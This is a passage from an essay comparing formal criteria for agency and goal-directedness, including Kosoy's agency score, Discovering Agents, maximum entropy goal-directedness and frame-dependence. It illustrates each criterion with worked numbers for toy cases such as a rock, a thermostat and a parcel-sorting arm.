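Even then, the arm may be unable to read foreign addresses. Arghal and colleagues checked for such limits by running standard capability tests on their language model before changing its environment, but the agency score does not account for these limits.

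### Should agency be a threshold or a degree?

*Discovering Agents* only divides systems into agents and non-agents, so the arm that breaks down halfway doesn't fit well into either category. Orseau and colleagues' posterior is a number between 0 and 1, but it measures how confident we should be that a system is an agent, not how much of an agent it is.

Orseau and colleagues assume that either the agent mixture or the device mixture explains the whole record. If we apply their formulas to the arm with four possible goals, the agent mixture has to treat half of the actions as errors, so its total is 127.7 nats. The device mixture's total is 79.4 nats if devices predict the sorting no better than chance and the last 50 parcels all belong to one context. So the odds are about 10^21 to 1 that the arm is a device, even though it sorted 50 parcels without a mistake.

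A third description, "an agent until some step, then a device", would take only about 20 nats, including 4.6 to specify the step. The switching model could include it if switches between goals and devices were allowed as well as switches between goals. The original comparison leaves this description out, so more evidence only strengthens the support for an answer that is partly wrong.

Treating agency as a matter of degree seems better suited to mixed systems, since a small change in behaviour or programming language shouldn't turn an agent into a non-agent. But in practice we sometimes need a cut-off. The outline *PreDCA* proposes that an AI looking for its user should consider only candidates whose g is in the range expected of humans. This range is meant to exclude candidates far more capable than any person, and it doesn't require agency itself to begin at a particular number of bits.

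### What does the best-scoring goal leave out?

For the arm that breaks down, two goals can score up to 48 and a third up to 41. If all three reach these limits, their probabilities are 49.8%, 49.8% and 0.4%. Reporting only one of the leading goals would hide the tie, which would matter to anyone who wanted to help the arm. An assistant that thought the arm's goal was to sort every parcel would repair it, while one that thought the goal was to use chute 4 would leave it alone. Shehab and colleagues note that some recent methods return the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour, though researchers don't agree on how to choose from it.

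The best-scoring goal can also be narrower than the real one. MacDermott and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal region in a small gridworld next to a cliff, then made the region larger. The agents' measured goal-directedness towards the whole region fell, because reaching it became easier. But when the method could choose any utility function over locations, the score stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest part of the region. The goal of reaching only those squares was harder to achieve by chance, so it looked like a better explanation.

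### Where and when is the system goal-directed?

A single score may also not show which parts of the behaviour serve a goal. The arm that breaks down scores at most 48 under the simplicity baseline, as does an arm that sorts all 100 parcels. Kosoy proved that when two policies have the same goal, the one with more goal-directed intelligence also achieves the goal better. But a policy that achieves the goal better doesn't always have more goal-directed intelligence, since one of these arms sorts twice as many parcels as the other.

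Scoring the two halves separately gives more information. The table shows the agency score alongside MacDermott and colleagues' comparison with chance and a measure from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). The 2025 measure compares a system's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities, where 0 means random performance and 1 means full use. We assume that the arm could have sorted every parcel.

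| Measure | First 50 | Last 50 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency score, simplicity (at most) | 48 | −2 | 48 |
| Prediction better than chance, in bits | 100 | 21 | 21 |
| Performance relative to capability | 1 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

The last 50 parcels give 21 bits because the arm is reliably wrong. Under MacDermott and colleagues' measure, avoiding a goal is as goal-directed as pursuing it, though they suggest a version that would make this number negative.

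We can score the two halves separately here because we already knew when the arm broke down. A run of 100 steps contains 5,050 possible spans of consecutive steps, so specifying one takes about 12 bits. Anyone who searches all the spans for the highest score should subtract those bits from that score, or they may mistake a lucky streak for goal-directed behaviour.

Short spans also limit the score. A list of n chutes takes about 2n + 10 bits, so a 30-bit list can match ten correctly sorted parcels, and their score is at most 30 − 12 = 18. A score of 48 requires a span of at least 25 parcels. Shorter spans locate a change more precisely but provide less evidence of what changed.

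Sometimes the purpose of the analysis determines the time span. *PreDCA* defines the user as an "instant-agent" that exists just before the AI starts, so that the AI can't influence the person later to change the goal it is supposed to infer. It wouldn't necessarily matter if the user was acting out of habit at that moment, because the formula scores their whole policy.

Dividing a system into parts raises the same problem of choice. MacDermott and colleagues' measure works for any chosen set of decisions and any variables they might affect. If we include the system's own actions among the target variables, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score. If we leave out the variable the system's goal concerns, the score may be misleadingly low. They therefore interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal involving the chosen variables, which doesn't rule out a goal involving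 others.

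## Do criteria built on other ideas reach the same verdicts?

Kosoy's score and the agent-or-device comparison both depend on how briefly we can state a goal. Other researchers have defined agency without measuring description length. Some look at whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Others look at how well a goal predicts the system's choices, or how consistently we can treat the system as rational.

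### Would the system adapt?

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly. *Discovering Agents* uses this example to criticise Orseau and colleagues, whose criterion considers only what a system actually does and so may mistake the rock for an agent. Under the paper's own test, the rock isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would probably change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

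Kosoy's score with the simplicity baseline rules out ordinary rocks because their behaviour is simple, but it can fail to rule out an object whose complicated form suits a goal by accident. Suppose a rock happens to fit a jagged break in a pipe, and we count its shape as its output. If the shape takes 80 bits to describe and "block the pipe" takes 12, the rock can score up to 68. ADAM would remove this score by subtracting the bits that describe the pipe. The adaptation test correctly rules out the rock without either calculation.

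To make the test precise, *Discovering Agents* uses causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each ordinary variable is paired with a mechanism variable that describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left, and the floor is so icy that the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If we change the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse knows this, it chooses left. Its decision rule therefore responds to the mechanism that places the cheese.

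Two further checks show what the mouse is adapting for. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it should stop responding to the cheese's location. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it should stop adjusting to the ice. The mouse passes both checks, so it cares about the cheese for its own sake and about its position only as a means.

This test works even for a single choice between two actions. Under the uniform baseline, g for such a choice is at most 1 bit, which is less than it takes to describe even a short goal. *Discovering Agents* raises the same objection to compression in general, because a policy this short leaves nothing to compress.

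### Thermostats and their designers

If someone changed a heater so that it cooled the room, an installed thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, if a plumber chose the rock to block the pipe, the rock and the plumber together are an agent, though the rock alone still isn't.

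*Discovering Agents* extends this to AI systems whose policies are trained by reinforcement learning. Training would produce a different policy in a different environment, so the training process counts as part of an agent. The finished policy generally doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent on its own. AlphaGo's policy network would therefore not count as an agent if its weights are fixed, even though describing the network takes far more bits than stating its goal.

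The adaptation test can also disagree with Kosoy's score about the guard who sits still until an alarm sounds. Suppose pressing a button locks the doors, and someone rewires the button to unlock them. A guard who can learn about the change would stop pressing the button and pass the test. A guard with a fixed plan of the building would keep pressing it and fail, but could still score up to 240 in the original building under the simplicity baseline.

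The fearful agent's result depends on which effects we change. The agent never tries moving, so it can't learn from experience that moving has become safe. But if it would leave a burning corner, it responds to a change in the effects of staying. The version that would stay whatever happened fails the test, as the rock does.

*Discovering Agents* says that humans easily meet its informal definition of an agent, because we can usually tell them what has changed. The diner who picks the healthiest dish on 80% of days would presumably pick a different one if the canteen changed its recipes, and so meets the definition. But the paper's proof that its algorithm finds the correct agents doesn't cover the diner, because it assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change.

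MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition doesn't explain what makes a variable a mechanism. We can represent the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when the representation includes them. They also wanted to measure degrees of agency, so they developed a measure based on prediction.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares how well a goal predicts a system's actions with how well random guessing does. A goal alone doesn't determine how competently the system pursues it, so they consider every achievable level of average utility and, for each one, take the most random policy that reaches it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its level of success.

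For a single choice, such a policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The number β represents competence: 0 means random choice, and larger values mean fewer mistakes. The measure is

MEG = max over β of the expected sum of [ln π_β(action) − ln(1/n)]

where π_β is the policy with competence β and n is the number of available actions. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, a β of ln 2 makes the mouse four times as likely to go towards the cheese as away from it. That matches a mouse that goes towards it 80% of the time, whose score was 0.19 nats.

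A system that chooses at random scores 0 on MEG. One that always takes the only optimal action gets the maximum. For 100 choices among four actions, that is 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats, or 200 bits, which equals the g of a perfect record under the uniform baseline. For the diner who is right 80% of the time, MEG is 0.96 bits per lunch, the same as the long-run growth of g. So for simple repeated choices, MEG is much like Kosoy's performance score with a uniform baseline and no penalty for the goal's complexity.

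Under MEG, the on-off thermostat gets the maximum score of 100 bits if, at every step, one of its two actions is better than the other. A thermostat wired backwards gets the same score for the same goal, because MEG also gives high scores for consistently doing the worst thing. Under Kosoy's formulas, the backwards thermostat scored −27 for that goal and needed the opposite goal to score well.

### When choices make no difference

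MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG is zero if a system's choices can't affect anything the utility depends on. Cutting the thermostat's wires therefore reduces its score to zero for every goal about the room's temperature. A stone that can't move also scores zero for getting cheese.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* calls this case "the cheese-craving stone" and questions what the zero means. When choices have no effect, zero is also the highest score that any behaviour could get, so the stone is as goal-directed towards cheese as anything in its position could be. The same is true of a mouse wandering around a maze with no cheese in it. I think zero is still the right MEG score, since knowing the goal doesn't help predict what the stone or the mouse does. The score is misleading only if we read it as proof that the mouse doesn't like cheese.

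The paper suggests that comparing performance with capability could avoid the problem. The stone is hard to classify under that approach too, because it has no abilities. If 0 means random performance and 1 means full use of one's abilities, the stone scores both 0 and 1.

MEG and Kosoy's score disagree more sharply when effects are possible but rare. Suppose the guard's movements matter only during an alarm, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. MEG averages over what actually happens, so even 200 bits of skill during an alarm would add only 0.0002 bits to the score for keeping intruders out. Kosoy's score could still reach 240, however rare the alarm.

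### An unknown goal without a simplicity penalty

If we don't know a system's goal, MEG takes the highest score among all the utility functions in a chosen class, without penalising long ones. A utility function that rewards exactly what the system does would always get the top score if the target variables didn't exclude the system's own actions, which is the only safeguard. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complexity as an alternative.

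This restriction doesn't help with a rock that could have rolled. A utility function can give the rock one point for every step it spends at its present spot. That function concerns location, not actions, but staying is the only optimal action, so the rock gets about 200 bits. If the rock can't roll, it gets zero. The result depends on which actions the modeller allows, as it did with the uniform baseline.

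The choice of variables also determines whether the diner's doughnuts count as mistakes. A doughnut is an error if utility can depend only on how healthy the meal is, but if utility can also depend on what was next to the till, the doughnuts become part of the goal with no added penalty.

MacDermott and colleagues tested how mistakes affect the score in a 4-by-10 gridworld. The agent gained 10 points per step at the goal, lost 10 on cliff squares and lost 1 everywhere else. Wind blew it one square towards the cliff 30% of the time. The table shows MEG in nats for agents that acted at random with probability ε and otherwise took the best action.

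| ε | Goal known | Goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

For comparison, a perfect agent scored 37.8 when the goal was known, so acting at random only a tenth of the time removed about 94% of the score. This is probably because MEG's model of a goal-directed agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these agents acted at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. When the goal was unknown, the search could find a utility function that fitted their mistakes better. A human who makes random mistakes may therefore score badly on the right goal and much better on a wrong one.

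The perfect agent scored 34.3 when the goal was unknown, although a search that includes the true goal should find a score of at least 37.8. The researchers searched for utility functions with a small neural network, and they note that this gives only a lower bound.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

These disagreements often come down to what the modeller includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They adopt a definition with four conditions. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. For a thermostat, the choices might look like this:

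| Condition | A choice that favours agency | A choice that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The whole wall unit | The temperature sensor alone |
| Source of action | Causal variables that start with the thermostat | Variables that include the person setting the dial |
| Goal | Any goal that fits the behaviour | Only a goal that is shorter than the switching rule |
| Adaptivity | Any change in output when the room gets colder | Only a change in the switching rule |

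All four conditions must hold, so one strict choice is enough to rule out the thermostat. Lenient choices let in a great deal. Abel and colleagues point out that we could ascribe to a rock the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Dismissing such goals requires a further principle, and they give as examples Occam's razor and maximum entropy, which underlie Kosoy's penalty and MEG respectively. They also note that *Discovering Agents* acknowledges that its results depend on the choice of variables.

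Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work. The argument shows that different frames can give different verdicts, but not that all frames are equally good. They suggest we might choose between frames by how well each helps us predict or explain a system, which was Dennett's original test.

### Are Kosoy's choices part of a frame?

The choice of baseline clearly affects the score. The formula in *PreDCA* uses a random policy drawn from a distribution ξ, and one reader asked which distribution that was. For the rock, changing from the uniform to the simplicity baseline lowers the score by 190 bits after 100 steps, and the gap grows with every further step, so the two baselines differ by more than a constant.

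Kosoy claims that changing the programming language changes scores by at most a constant. Suppose that translating between two languages takes 60 bits in either direction. Changing the language can then alter g and K(U) by up to 60 bits each, and so the agency score by up to 120. The planning controller, at up to 340, would still score higher than the on-off thermostat, at −2. The chess champion scores at most 47, only 49 bits above the thermostat, so their order could change.

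The translation constant therefore answers the objection for very high scores and for scores that grow without limit. AIXI's ADAM value is infinite in every language, so no choice of language can give it a score as low as a rock's. But every system that a computer can run has a finite value, and we saw that even very capable ones may have values below 100 if computing time isn't counted. The constant also has no upper limit, because we can always design a stranger language. In practice we rely on a reasonable language, and choosing one is part of the frame.

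There is still a good reason to choose the simplicity baseline. It credits a goal only if stating the goal takes fewer bits than describing the behaviour directly, which is a version of the predictive test that Abel and colleagues suggest for choosing frames. Someone who doesn't care about short descriptions could reject that reason. More facts about the rock wouldn't resolve the dispute, because it would be about what we want goal ascriptions to do.

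### Consistency over time

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* makes the observer's choice part of the theory. An observer ascribes to the system an imagined environment, which represents its beliefs, and an event that counts as success, which represents its goal. The ascription is permissible if no other policy would make success more likely.

The observer updates the imagined environment after each observation and action, and the ascription holds only if the rest of the system's policy is also optimal for the updated version. The update follows Bayes' rule but also assumes that the system hasn't succeeded yet, for the same reason that the tidying robot should keep looking for balls when it is 90% sure that it has finished.

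This requirement excludes very little. If a system has unlimited memory and computing power, an ascription that is permissible at the start always has a permissible update. Every system also has at least one permissible ascription, even if it is only a trivial one in which all policies do equally well. The rock and the thermostat therefore both behave as if they were agents.

An ascription is more informative if the policy is the only optimal one for it. Every deterministic policy has such an ascription, as we saw with the fearful agent, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that no other policy does. The rock therefore has one, but a diner who makes truly random mistakes doesn't, because a random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is optimal, each of them is too. By this standard, a rock's goal can completely explain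 its behaviour and a noisy human's can't, though most of us would expect the reverse.

Limits on memory can change this result. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail. Turning off with a probability of 1/2 succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do. So random behaviour can be uniquely optimal for an agent with limited memory. But the paper shows that in a problem of this kind, no ascription updates in the required way.

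The framework doesn't determine which permissible ascription is best, and McGregor and colleagues doubt that behaviour can separate agents from non-agents at all. They suspect that limits on cognition might help pick out the useful ascriptions. Kosoy's penalty for long goals is another way to pick them out.

### Regulating, appraising and choosing

More recent work still uses the thermostat as a test case. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) begin with a set of acceptable states that an observer chooses, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 °C. A system is a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, it and its surroundings stay within that set for ever. They prove that an observer can then interpret the system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, although the beliefs may be trivial.

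A working thermostat qualifies as a good regulator. So would one stuck on "off" in a climate where the room never leaves the acceptable temperature range, because the definition doesn't require the system to make any difference. An undisturbed rock is also a good regulator of its own position. Virgo and colleagues treat the acceptable set as something the observer imposes on the system, so they wouldn't conclude that the rock wants to stay where it is.

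Two papers from 2026 use stricter criteria. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* gives the thermostat partial credit for feedback, since it senses the effect of its own switching. But the thermostat neither weighs the significance of what it senses nor revises how it responds, so the paper calls it a delegated system rather than a delegated agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* says that a thermostat "merely reacts", because it has no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives. Both papers require something inside the system that a record of its switching might not reveal. By these criteria, the planning controller and an on-off thermostat could get different verdicts even in a small shed where they switch the heater at the same times and Kosoy's score can't separate them.

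### The verdicts side by side

Verdicts in italics follow from a definition or from the worked numbers, but the researchers don't state them. The guard's alarm is possible but very unlikely, the diner is right 80% of the time, and the arm sorts 50 parcels before it breaks down.

| Criterion | Rock | Thermostat | Idle guard | Noisy diner | Arm that breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's score, simplicity baseline | No clear goal | *No clear goal* | *Can score high* | *Can score high* | *Can score high, but goals tie* |
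| Kosoy's score, uniform baseline | *High if it could roll* | *High* | *High* | *High* | *High, with the fault as part of the goal* |
| Agent or device | *Depends on the list of goals* | Borderline | *Same as the rock if no alarm sounds* | | *Device* |
| Adapts when its actions have different effects | Not an agent | Agent only with its design process | *Agent if it can learn of the change* | Agent | *Not an agent if its rule is fixed* |
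| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Zero if it can't affect the outcome, *high if it could roll* | *High* | *Near zero for keeping intruders out* | *About half the maximum* | *About a tenth of the maximum for sorting* |
| Frame-dependence | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | *Depends on the frame* | *Depends on the frame* | *Depends on the frame* |
| Formal intentional stance | *As if an agent* | As if an agent | *As if an agent* | *As if an agent, but no goal fully specifies random mistakes* | *As if an agent* |
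| Good regulator | *Yes, with trivial beliefs* | Yes | | | |
| Appraisal and revision | *Not an agent* | Not an agent | | | |
| Internal evaluation of alternatives | *Not an agent* | Not an agent | | | |
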